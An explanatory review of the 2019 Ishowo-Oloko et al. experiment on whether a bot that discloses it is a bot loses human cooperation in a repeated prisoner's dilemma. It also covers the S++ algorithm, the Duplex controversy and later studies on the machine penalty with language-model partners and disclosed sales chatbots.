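# Ishowo-Oloko et al. (2019): does a bot lose human cooperation by saying it is a bot?

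## What was the study asking, and how do its game and its bot work?

A bot is a program that acts as a partner in a game, a conversation or a transaction. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked whether a bot becomes less effective once people know it is a bot. Their bot got more cooperation from people than human partners did, but it lost that advantage when the experimenters told players it was a bot.

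The question involves both computer science and psychology, and the team came from both fields. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and Zakariyah Soroye worked in computer science at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, and Talal Rahwan at New York University Abu Dhabi. Jean-François Bonnefon is a psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics. Iyad Rahwan held posts at the MIT Media Lab and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Jacob Crandall, of Brigham Young University, designed the learning algorithm that made the bot's decisions, so the team was partly testing its own work.

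Two words in the paper's title have narrow meanings. Efficiency is how much cooperation a partner draws from the human player; Ishowo-Oloko et al. leave speed and customer satisfaction to future research. Transparency means telling a person that the partner is a bot, not explaining how the program reaches its decisions.

### Why disclosure might cost anything

Research well before 2019 gave reason to expect that people would cooperate less with a partner they knew was a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite a 1996 prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which Sara Kiesler and colleagues used human and computer partners, for the finding that people break promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) reviews related work in which people lied and cheated more when they believed their partner was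 a machine, and offered machines less when negotiating who would join a team. Researchers now call this reduced cooperation the machine penalty, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that some language-model partners avoid it.

Why people hold back is less clear. They may dislike dealing with machines, but they may also have a belief about how the machine works, which matters a great deal in a game of many rounds. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* describes an experiment of about 50 rounds in which people cooperated more with a human than with a computer. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they thought they could influence a human partner's choices but that the computer responded at random. In fact, the computer played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, in 80% of rounds. A player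 gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that chooses at random. So a low cooperation rate with bots, which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call a prejudice, could partly be a sensible response to a mistaken belief about how the bot plays.

The public argument about whether bots should disclose that they are bots intensified in May 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a phone assistant, at the company's developer conference. In the recordings, Duplex talked to staff at a hair salon and a restaurant. It spoke with human-sounding hesitations, and Fortune (2018) reported that the staff apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the performance "horrifying". Google promised to build disclosure into the product, though according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself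 On Phone Calls* it did not explain how. Scientific American reported that by the time Google was testing Duplex with selected businesses, the calls began by announcing that the caller was the Google Assistant.

The 2019 article opens with the controversy over Duplex, which gave the team a reason to care about the answer, but the experiment came first. The team collected its data in five sessions between 2 December 2017 and 13 January 2018, finishing almost four months before the Duplex demonstration. The experiment also involved a much simpler kind of encounter, in which the bot did not speak and only chose between two moves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concede that this is a long way from a natural conversation with something like Duplex.

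### The game

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of many rounds, without first seeing the other's choice for that round. The article's main text gives only the payoff for mutual cooperation, 3 points each. The other payoffs below are illustrative, but they are the usual ones. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) used the same four numbers, divided by five, in an earlier experiment reported in *Learning in Repeated Games*.

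| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | Player 3, partner 3 | Player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | Player 1, partner 1 |

In a single round, if the partner cooperates, the player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and the partner can reason the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

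Repetition changes the sums, because a partner can answer this round's defection in the next. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and copying the player's previous move from then on. Five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Player | Partner | Player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
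| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 12 | 12 |

The player gained 2 extra points in round 2 but still finished with fewer than the 15 that steady cooperation would have earned. Constant defection does worse. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, works through 20 rounds against tit-for-tat. On the scale used here, a player who always defects averages 1.2 points a round, and one who always cooperates averages 3.

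A purely selfish player has reason to cooperate if another round is likely enough. Let δ be the probability of another round, and suppose the partner answers any defection by defecting for good. Cooperating throughout then has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting pays 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half or more. Participants in the 2019 experiment played at least 50 rounds, so they had a strong incentive to keep a good relationship going. But the calculation assumes that the partner reacts to what the player does. A player who is told the partner is a bot, and assumes its moves are fixed or random, has no such reason to cooperate.

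### The bot

The bot runs a program called S++, which is an expert algorithm. The "experts" are ready-made strategies, and the program has to learn which of them to follow. Crandall points out that no single strategy has to suit every partner, and that the program can learn quickly because much of the work is done before play begins. Many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to find a good strategy, which is more than any human volunteer will play.

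Before the first round, S++ uses the payoff table to compute a set of strategies, E, called experts. Some experts offer the other player a compromise and keep to it. Others, called trigger strategies, back their offer with a threat. A cautious expert secures the highest payoff it can guarantee, which in this game is 1 point a round from always defecting. A learning expert looks for the best reply to the other player's past behaviour.

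The bot's threats are proportionate. Suppose a trigger strategy offers mutual cooperation and the human defects, earning 5 points instead of 3. The bot then defects until the human is worse off than if they had cooperated. The human loses 2 points in the first round of punishment, which only cancels the gain, so the bot defects for a second round before it returns to the offer.

Only some of the compromises are fair. Both players could cooperate in every round and get 3 each. They could take turns exploiting one another and average 2.5 each. Or the bot could defect in every other round while the human always cooperated, so that the bot averaged 4 and the human 1.5.

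Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, set out how S++ chooses among its experts. It gives each expert e_j a potential, ρ_j: the highest average payoff that this expert could bring, which in practice means the payoff if the partner goes along with it. Steady cooperation has a potential of 3, taking turns 2.5, and the lopsided arrangement 4. S++ also keeps an aspiration level, α, the average payoff per round that it currently expects to be able to earn. In the 2019 experiment α started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. At the start of each cycle S++ keeps only the experts whose potential reaches that level:

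E(t) = { e_j in E : ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t) }

Setting α to 3 rules out taking turns but allows both steady cooperation and the lopsided arrangement, so S++ does not always play fair. In the 2014 experiment, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues watched copies of S++ play each other at Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. The copies tried to force each other to give way in the early rounds before they began to cooperate.

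From the experts that remain, S++ picks one by a "satisficing" rule: it stays with a strategy that is earning the aspiration level and otherwise tries others. It follows its choice for m rounds, works out the average payoff R over those rounds, and updates the aspiration level:

α(t + m) = λ^m × α(t) + (1 − λ^m) × R

The new level is a weighted average of the old level and recent earnings. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is called the learning rate, which is a little confusing because a higher λ makes α change more slowly.

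For a worked case, take λ = 0.9 and m = 2, both chosen only for illustration. S++ starts with α = 3 and cooperates for two rounds. The human cooperates and then defects, so the bot earns 3 and then 0, and R = 1.5. The update gives

α = 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 1.5 = 2.715

Taking turns has a potential of 2.5, which is still below the α of 2.715. If both players defect in the next two rounds, R is 1 and α drops to 0.81 × 2.715 + 0.19 × 1, or about 2.39, so taking turns now qualifies. Steady cooperation still qualifies too, but S++ is less likely to try for it because it has more options to choose from.

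Because the bot adapts to its partner, the measured effect of disclosure will include the bot's response to its partner as well as the partner's response to the label. If the word "bot" makes people defect more, the bot's aspiration level falls and it tries for mutual cooperation less often, which gives people less reason to cooperate with it. A bot with one fixed strategy would have made people's attitudes easier to measure, although an adaptive one is probably closer to what a company would use.

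### How S++ had done with people before

S++ performed very well against other programs. Crandall and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game, using six measures and three game lengths, from 100 to 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second every time, with an average rank of 1.2, while the runner-up averaged 3.7. A generous version of tit-for-tat averaged only 15.3, because it does well in prisoner's dilemmas but much less well in other games.

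S++ was less successful with people. The 2014 experiment paired 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, with one another and with several programs over four games. Against human partners, S++ earned about as much as humans did. Crandall and colleagues also found that people cooperated with S++ about as often as with each other, though not very often in either case.

Their remedy was S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a version of S++ that can exchange messages with its partner. It picks from a list of set phrases to propose plans, make threats and comment on how the game is going, and it takes the partner's proposals into account when it chooses an expert. In a study with 66 volunteers and three games, messages roughly doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated. This happened in pairs of humans as well as when humans played S#, so the gain came from communication and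 was not specific to the machine.

S++ and S# are steadier than people. After two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, the program seldom stopped cooperating, while many human players did, and almost all of those who did earned less as a result. The program's weakness, at least when it cannot talk, may be its tendency to take risks. Whiting and colleagues had players divide up a set of blocks, a game in which the most profitable arrangement requires each side to trust the other to take turns. None of the ten pairs of people who played in silence reached that arrangement, and most settled for a safer, less profitable one. Silent pairs of bots often tried for the riskier one. A person and a bot may therefore fail to cooperate even when both are trying to, because they are aiming for different arrangements. The prisoner's dilemma leaves less room for this misunderstanding, since cooperating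 in every round is the obvious fair solution.

The team used S++ without messages for the 2019 experiment. Participants in the 2014 experiment and in the S# study did not know whether their partner was a human or a program, and many of those who played S# could not tell it from a person. In the new experiment, the team told players before they started which of the two their partner was, but gave about half of them the wrong answer.

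## What did the experiment do, and what do its numbers show?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each of them played at least 50 rounds on a site that the team had built for the experiment. About half had a human partner and half had S++. Within each half, the team told some players the truth about their partner and misled the others, which made four groups:

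| | Players told "human" | Players told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 170 | 180 |
| Bot partner | 160 (opaque bot) | 188 (transparent bot) |

The experiment has a 2×2 design that crosses what the partner is, human or bot, with what the player is told it is. It needs the false labels because a bot differs from a human both in name and in how it plays. With only truthful labels, nobody could tell which of these differences people were reacting to.

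After the game, the team asked players to recall what they had been told about their partner. Ten answered incorrectly, and the team dropped their data and their partners' data, 20 data points in all. Another 56 people declined to take part or dropped out, without giving reasons. The recall question tested only memory, so a player could correctly answer "human" and still suspect a bot. If many did, the experiment understates how much people's beliefs about their partner matter.

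The article and its reporting summary, a form that the journal publishes with it, also give different accounts of how players were assigned to groups. The article describes random assignment to the four groups. The summary describes a repeating sequence in which the first two people to sign up played each other and the third played a bot. That would give two people with human partners for every one with a bot, or about 465 and 233 of the 698 players. The actual numbers were 350 and 348, which would fit a sequence with two bot games after each human pair. Neither document reconciles the two accounts, and the article leaves further details of the set-up to its supplementary notes.

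This is probably not a serious problem for the main finding. Players could hardly have chosen their place in the queue, and the rota determined who got a bot partner, not who was told they had one. A faulty rota would therefore distort the comparison between bots and humans more than the comparison between labels.

### How much people cooperated

Counting both labels together, people cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. Over 50 rounds that is 23 cooperative moves against 20 or 21, so the bot's lead was small. (The figure of under 30% that Crandall and colleagues gave for people playing S++ in their earlier study is not comparable, because it counts only rounds in which both sides cooperated, across four different games.)

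The bot gained its lead because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while cooperation with bots held roughly steady. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the way S++ rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

The label worked against the bot. In all 50 rounds, players cooperated less with purported bots than with purported humans, and the team puts the cost of disclosure at about ten percentage points. The article shows the four groups' cooperation rates as curves and does not state their averages, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate. If the ten-point gap was the same for both kinds of partner, the averages were about:

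- 51% with a bot that players thought was human
- 46% with a human whom players knew to be human
- 41% with a bot that players knew to be a bot
- 36% with a human whom players thought was a bot

On these estimates, when the bot discloses that it is a bot, it goes from getting five points more cooperation than an openly human partner to getting five points less. By the end of the game, though, the transparent bot got as much cooperation as the humans did, because cooperation between humans had fallen so far.

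To test these patterns, the team ran a multilevel binomial regression on the decisions from all the rounds. This method estimates how each factor changes the chance that a player cooperates, while accounting for some people cooperating more than others. Each result is given as a z value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. By convention, a z value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

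The bot label had a z of −3.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower cooperation. The round number had a z of −8.2, which reflects the general decline in cooperation. The interaction between the round number and the partner's true nature had a z of 8.3, meaning that cooperation declined less with actual bots. No other effect was significant, so there was no clear sign that the gap between the labels changed with experience.

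The z of 8.3 is probably too high. The model lets the starting level of cooperation vary by player but not the rate of decline, which tends to make differences in trend look more certain than they are. The z for the label does not have this problem.

More importantly, the regression does not directly test the transparent bot against the openly human partner. It tests the label's effect across both kinds of partner together, although the claim that disclosure makes the bot "less efficient than an actual human" depends on the direct comparison. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask readers to compare the curves instead. It is fairly safe to conclude that the bot label lowered cooperation, but less certain that it left the bot worse than a human rather than about as good. The team deposited its data and code in a public archive, so anyone could run the missing test.

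### The first three rounds

The abstract describes a "prior bias against bots". The cleanest place to look for one is round 1, when players know the label and have seen nothing of how their partner behaves. The team ran a separate regression for each of the first three rounds, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report these coefficients:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner called human | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.47 | 0.40 |
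| Each earlier cooperative move by the partner | – | 0.98 | 0.63 |

If the coefficients are on the usual log-odds scale, and half of the players would cooperate with a purported bot, then a coefficient of 0.47 means that about 62% would cooperate with a purported human. A coefficient of 0.40 means about 60% would, and 0.13 means about 53%.

The label made no significant difference to the opening move, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a prior bias against bots. Perhaps people gave the bot the benefit of the doubt at first, and the label then affected how they interpreted its moves. They may see cooperation in round 1 as an offer if they think it comes from a human, but as a machine following a script if they think it comes from a bot.

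The round 1 result does not rule out a bias against bots. The standard error is 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.42. In the same example, if 50% of people cooperated with a purported bot, between 46% and 60% would cooperate with a purported human. The data are therefore compatible with no penalty for bots and, only just, with a ten-point penalty on the first move. The team did not test whether the effect grew between rounds 1 and 2, and the difference between 0.13 and 0.47 could be noise.

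In round 2, a partner's cooperative first move had about twice as large an effect on cooperation as a human label did (0.98 against 0.47; see the bottom row of the table).

### What ten points cost

Ten percentage points over 50 rounds is five more defections by the human player. To turn that into points, take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the player defects instead of cooperating, the partner's payoff changes as follows:

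- If the partner cooperated, it gets 0 instead of 3 and loses 3 points.
- If the partner defected, it gets 1 instead of 5 and loses 4 points.

Five extra defections therefore directly reduce the partner's score by 15 to 20 points. That is 10 to 13% of the 150 points each player would earn if both cooperated throughout, though few games can have gone that well. If both players cooperated at random half of the time, each would average 2.25 points a round, or about 112 over the game, and the same loss would be 13 to 18% of that total.

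This calculation leaves out the bot's retaliation. The ten points already include any human defections that the bot's punishments provoked, but not the bot's own extra defections, each of which lowers the human's payoff by 3 or 4 points.

The bot's aspiration level suggests that the transparent bot defected more. The level fell over the course of the game when S++ played people, and it fell further when the bot was transparent. In 50 simulated games between copies of S++, it stayed much higher. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report a t value of −14.9 for the effect of transparency (t is read much like z), but this overstates the certainty. They describe a plain linear regression, which treats the readings as independent. Each aspiration level depends partly on the one before, so fifty readings from one game carry much less information than fifty independent readings would. The direction of the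 effect is still what one would expect, since people defected more against transparent bots.

The falling aspiration level complicates another claim in the abstract, that people kept their bias even though they experienced the bots' cooperative attitudes. People who knew they were playing a bot probably met a less cooperative bot than the others. Some of their reluctance to cooperate late in the game may have been a fair response to how the bot was playing by then.

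The cooperation rate also doesn't measure how well the game went for both players. Suppose S++ gets the human to cooperate in all 50 rounds but itself defects in every second round. The bot is perfectly efficient by the article's measure, because the human's cooperation rate is 100%, but it earns 200 points and the human earns 75.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that cooperating can lead to exploitation, but they point out that players who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.52 among those with human partners and 0.58 among those with bots. This is decent evidence that cooperators were not usually exploited. Cooperating never earns a player more within a single round, so the link must come from how partners behaved over time. But it may partly reflect luck in who was paired with whom, since a player with an easygoing partner will tend both to cooperate more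 and to earn more. The correlations also leave most of the variation in earnings unexplained, about 73% with humans and 66% with bots.

### Was it prejudice?

The best evidence that the label itself matters comes from the 180 people who played with a human but were told it was a bot. Their partners were ordinary people, so no quirk of S++ can explain why they cooperated less. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), who include two members of the 2019 team, used the same method in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. They argue that it is the proper way to measure the machine penalty in a repeated game, because a real machine's odd behaviour can disrupt cooperation even if people are not reluctant to deal with machines.

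The size of the label's effect depends partly on how human partners reacted to each other, so it isn't a pure measure of attitudes. A player who defects because of the label provokes defections in return, which widens the gap. The effect could be larger still in pairs where both players believed they were playing a bot. There must have been some such pairs, because if every pair had received one human label and one bot label, the two groups would have been equal in size, not 170 and 180.

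Even then, "prejudice" may be the wrong word. Some people may cooperate less because they think a bot ignores what they do, and others because they see no point in being generous to a program. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, people's concern for their partner's payoff mostly vanished when no human received the machine's earnings. The 2019 experiment cannot separate these motives from dislike of machines.

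As a remedy, the team told another 190 people, before they played a transparent bot, that according to the data people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These people cooperated about as much as players who had not received the advice. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that "simple debiasing" cannot solve the problem. This leaves open whether a fuller explanation would work, because the team did not tell players that the bot adapts to its partner, rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Someone who believed that the bot moved at random was given no reason to believe the advice. The team suggests that future studies describe the bot's ability to learn and its cooperative tendencies, which would be a better test of whether mistaken beliefs are the problem.

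### A false label is not silence

Players in all four groups were told, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was a human or a bot. The ten-point drop is therefore the difference between bots labeled as bots and bots falsely labeled as humans. The experiment had no group that was told nothing, so it did not measure how much a bot loses by disclosing that it is a bot rather than not mentioning it.

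The article blurs this distinction. Its introduction describes concealment as passively letting people think they are dealing with a human, but in the experiment the team actively told them so. The press summary, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, uses both "hide" and "impersonate" for what the successful bots did, and "impersonate" is closer to what happened. Both texts also describe cooperation as dropping "as soon as" the bots revealed themselves, but no bot revealed anything during a game. The experimenters supplied the label at the start, and the drop is a difference in cooperation between two groups of people.

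How much disclosure lowers cooperation depends on what people assume when they aren't told whether their partner is a bot. Cooperation was roughly 51% with an opaque bot and 41% with a transparent one. Suppose people who guess "human" or "bot" behave like people who were told so. If everyone guesses "human", disclosure would lower cooperation by ten points. If half guess "bot", cooperation without a label would be about 46%, and disclosure would lower it by five points. If everyone guesses "bot", disclosure would make no difference. People who are unsure may behave differently, which is a reason to test this directly, as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* does by including a setting without labels.

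### Where the result might apply

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues chose the prisoner's dilemma to represent situations where cooperation gives the best result but temptation or distrust gets in the way. Their example is a help desk, where a customer might get a quicker answer from a bot but waits for a human instead. They also give an opposite example, in which people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they don't have to worry about embarrassing it.

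The result is harder to apply to a short phone call like the ones Duplex made. The bot's advantage over humans built up over many rounds, as cooperation declined in human pairs and S++ kept its partners cooperating, but a restaurant booking has no such history. The closest comparison in the experiment is round 1, where the label had no significant effect, although players presumably expected to meet the same partner again. The ten-point figure applies better to long relationships, such as an online negotiation with repeated offers or a bot that works with the same person every day.

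Talal Rahwan told el-Showk (2019), in *Human bias burdens bots*, that what a bot loses by being transparent may depend on the context. He called finding out which applications have such a tradeoff "an open research question".

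## Have later experiments found the same cost of disclosure?

Most later experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, but the size of the drop varies greatly. Two experiments with language models found no drop, while in one on sales calls, disclosure cut the bot's sales by about four-fifths.

The experiments also measure different things. A direct test of disclosure keeps the bot the same and varies only what people know about it. Many studies instead compare a known machine partner with a human one. That comparison can reveal a machine penalty, but it can't show how people would have treated the same machine without being told what it was.

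### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

One explanation for the 2019 result is that people expect bots to be poor partners. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Algorithm exploitation*, using games that people played only once, so nobody could reward or punish anyone later. They told each player truthfully whether the partner was a human or an AI, and set the AI to cooperate with the same probability as human players had.

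In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. But similar shares expected their partner to cooperate (59% with a human and 52% with an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

The gap was much wider in a trust game, in which the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Choosing the equal split carries no risk, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. 75% of second players chose it when the first player was human, compared with 34% when the first player was an AI.

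People seemed to take advantage of the AI mainly when they earned more by doing so, rather than to beat it for its own sake. In another game, the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. In that game, 86% of people cooperated with a human and 80% with an AI, and the difference was not significant.

In a game played once, the penalty for disclosure measures how much goodwill people feel towards their partner. The 2019 experiment poses a different problem because its game lasted 50 rounds. A lack of goodwill may have started some of the defections, but it doesn't explain why people would keep defecting when that lowered their own payoffs. Mistaken beliefs about how the bot plays could explain that.

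People's willingness to cooperate with machines also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American players. The table gives the share who cooperated.

| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
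|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Players who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which slightly overstates the result. The ten-point gap in the Japanese trust game was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real penalty of that size. It is safer to conclude that the penalty in the trust game was smaller in Japan than in the United States.

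### Who gets the machine's money

Perhaps people feel little guilt about exploiting a machine because they think nobody loses by it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States that varied this belief. In each of 30 rounds, the decision makers chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for themselves. The experimenters told different groups different things about where a machine partner's earnings would go.

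| Partner | How often people chose the less selfish option |
|---|---|
| Human | 30% |
| Machine, another participant gets its earnings | 24% |
| Machine, its programmer gets its earnings | 24% |
| Machine keeps its earnings | 13% |
| Machine, nobody gets its earnings | 9% |
| Machine, no information about its earnings | 14% |

People who received no information behaved much like those who thought the machine kept the money. Of the 160 earlier studies that the team reviewed, 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's payoffs. Going by these figures, the penalty in such a study would be about 15 points, or about six if people knew that somebody received the money.

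Outside the laboratory, bots usually do earn money for someone, so the penalty for disclosure should be smaller there. But people may care less about a company's profits than about another participant's pay.

### One partner under two labels

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports the later experiment closest in design to the 2019 one. In its first study, 2,053 American adults played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was either a bot or a human. The partner was always a simple program that cooperated every time, defected every time, moved at random or played tit-for-tat. Because the first three strategies ignore what the player does, they avoid a complication of using S++, which cooperates less when people are reluctant to cooperate with it.

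The label still had a large effect. Harrell and Traeger report an odds ratio of 0.35, so the bot label cut the odds of cooperating by about two-thirds. At that ratio, someone who would cooperate with a human half the time would cooperate with a bot about 26% of the time. The average gap across all players would be smaller, because some people nearly always cooperate and others almost never do, whatever the label.

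The effect also depended on how the partner played. When the partner always cooperated, the gap in cooperation between the labels widened over the ten rounds, which looks like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. When the partner always defected, people were cooperating more with the supposed bot by round 7. Harrell and Traeger suggest that players were trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or tolerated behaviour from it that they would not accept from a person.

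Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who really was human. People who thought they had just played a bot cooperated less with this new partner (an odds ratio of 0.48), even after allowing for how they had behaved in the first game. In the first study, both partners came from the same experimental group, so two reluctant players may have made each other less cooperative. A second study mixed the groups, and Harrell and Traeger report that the effect carried over to human partners across the two studies. A bot label may therefore also reduce cooperation with people who had nothing to do with the bot.

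This is strong evidence that the label matters, but it has the same limitation as the 2019 experiment, because the alternative to the label "bot" was the false label "human". *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of saying nothing. Its 3,552 participants played several two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision. When participants knew ChatGPT was deciding, they were less fair, less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative, and they coordinated less well. Dvorak and colleagues found no such decline when participants were unsure whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding.

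So people who are unsure seem to behave more as if they were facing a human than a machine. If that holds elsewhere, a bot that says nothing about what it is would keep most of the advantage of claiming to be human, and disclosure would reduce cooperation nearly as much as the comparison with a false label suggests. But these participants knew that an AI might be involved, whereas someone who answers the phone may not consider the possibility.

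### Language models that escaped the penalty

Two experiments published in 2026 suggest otherwise. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a team including Talal Rahwan, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before each round, the two players sent each other two messages.

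The machine partners ran on GPT-4, and the team gave each one of three characters. "Cooperative" agents tried to get the best joint result, and "selfish" agents tried to get the best result for themselves. "Fair" agents balanced the two, with slightly more weight on their own payoff. When students knew what they were playing, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones.

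The cooperative agents did worse than the fair ones. They almost always cooperated, so students could safely take advantage of them. The fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. The people who analysed their reasoning attributed most of these defections to avoiding risk or an unequal result. The team hypothesises that people respond to a partner whose cooperation is conditional, as human cooperation is. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary promise-breaking separately from an agent's other traits, so the link is only a correlation.

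The penalty also hadn't completely disappeared. Students made more agreements to cooperate with fair agents than with other humans, but they broke those agreements more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. With 144 people in each group, the data are compatible with a remaining penalty of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

The team told half of the students only that they would be playing "intelligent machines or humans", without saying which their partners were. The key results stayed the same, which is evidence that the fair agents' success did not depend on whether students knew what their partners were. But it doesn't show that disclosure did not reduce cooperation. The fair agents could match human partners in both settings and still get less cooperation in one than in the other, particularly if the mention of machines made students warier of human partners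 as well.

The second experiment tested how much talking increases cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most played GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one conversation before each game, and 85% with a conversation before every round. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated 76% of the time.

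In the games without chat, the AI nearly always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. Chat probably changed what people believed about the AI. When the AI set out a rule for the game in its messages, it nearly always said it would cooperate for as long as the human did and answer defection with defection. The advice that the 2019 team gave some of its players contained no such information.

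Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there was no machine penalty once people could talk. The AI's eight-point lead over human partners is less certain, because it was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games. The games with AI chat were also played at Lancaster, while those with human partners or without chat were played at Birmingham. A difference between the two groups of students could explain the eight-point lead, though hardly a jump of 35 points.

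This experiment also did not test disclosure, because everyone who played the AI knew what it was. It cannot show whether they would have cooperated even more with an undisclosed AI. In 2019 the undisclosed bot did better than human partners, so a bot can lose some cooperation by disclosing what it is and still do as well as a human. The experiment also had no group of humans playing each other without chat, so it cannot show whether talking removed a penalty or whether there was none to begin with.

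### Disclosure on real phone calls

Field experiments offer a more realistic comparison, because a bot that doesn't disclose that it is a bot usually says nothing about it. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports on more than 6,200 customers randomly assigned to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said it was a bot before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

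That is a far larger loss than in the 2019 game, where a ten-point drop from a cooperation rate of about 51% is a fall of roughly one-fifth. The chatbot had been one of the company's best sellers, but with 20% of its sales left, it makes about a fifth as many as a proficient worker. An inexperienced worker makes about a quarter as many, so on these figures the chatbot sells slightly less than a beginner once it is disclosed.

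Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were shorter. They thought the bot knew less and had less empathy, although disclosure didn't change how competent it was. Hang-ups don't fully explain the result, which held when the researchers accounted for them. A sales call is still a hard test for a bot, because the customer hasn't asked for it and loses little by ending it, whereas a player in a 50-round game has to stay and see how the bot behaves.

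The loss was smaller when the disclosure came late, and among customers who had more experience of AI. Late disclosure presumably helps because customers can judge the bot on the conversation they have already heard. But until then they don't know they are talking to a bot, so some of the sales saved may depend on the ignorance that disclosure is supposed to remove.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a second field experiment, in which disclosure did much less harm. The researchers worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its chatbot called 11,000 drivers to offer them work. In some calls it introduced itself as an AI, and in some it used a more human-sounding style, with interjections such as "well" and fillers such as "uh".

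The table uses regression results from Xu and colleagues' online appendix. It shows changes in percentage points compared with a plain-sounding bot that did not disclose that it was a bot. Roughly 85% of drivers responded to that bot, and 35% showed an intention to take the load.

| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, plain | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
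| Undisclosed, human-sounding | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Disclosed, human-sounding | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure lowered response by 11.1 points for the plain bot and by 5.5 points for the human-sounding bot (the gap between 7.3 and 1.8), so sounding human about halved the drop. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from the researcher's university, UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, describes the benefit of sounding human as similar with or without disclosure. That is true of drivers' intentions to take a load, but not of their responses.

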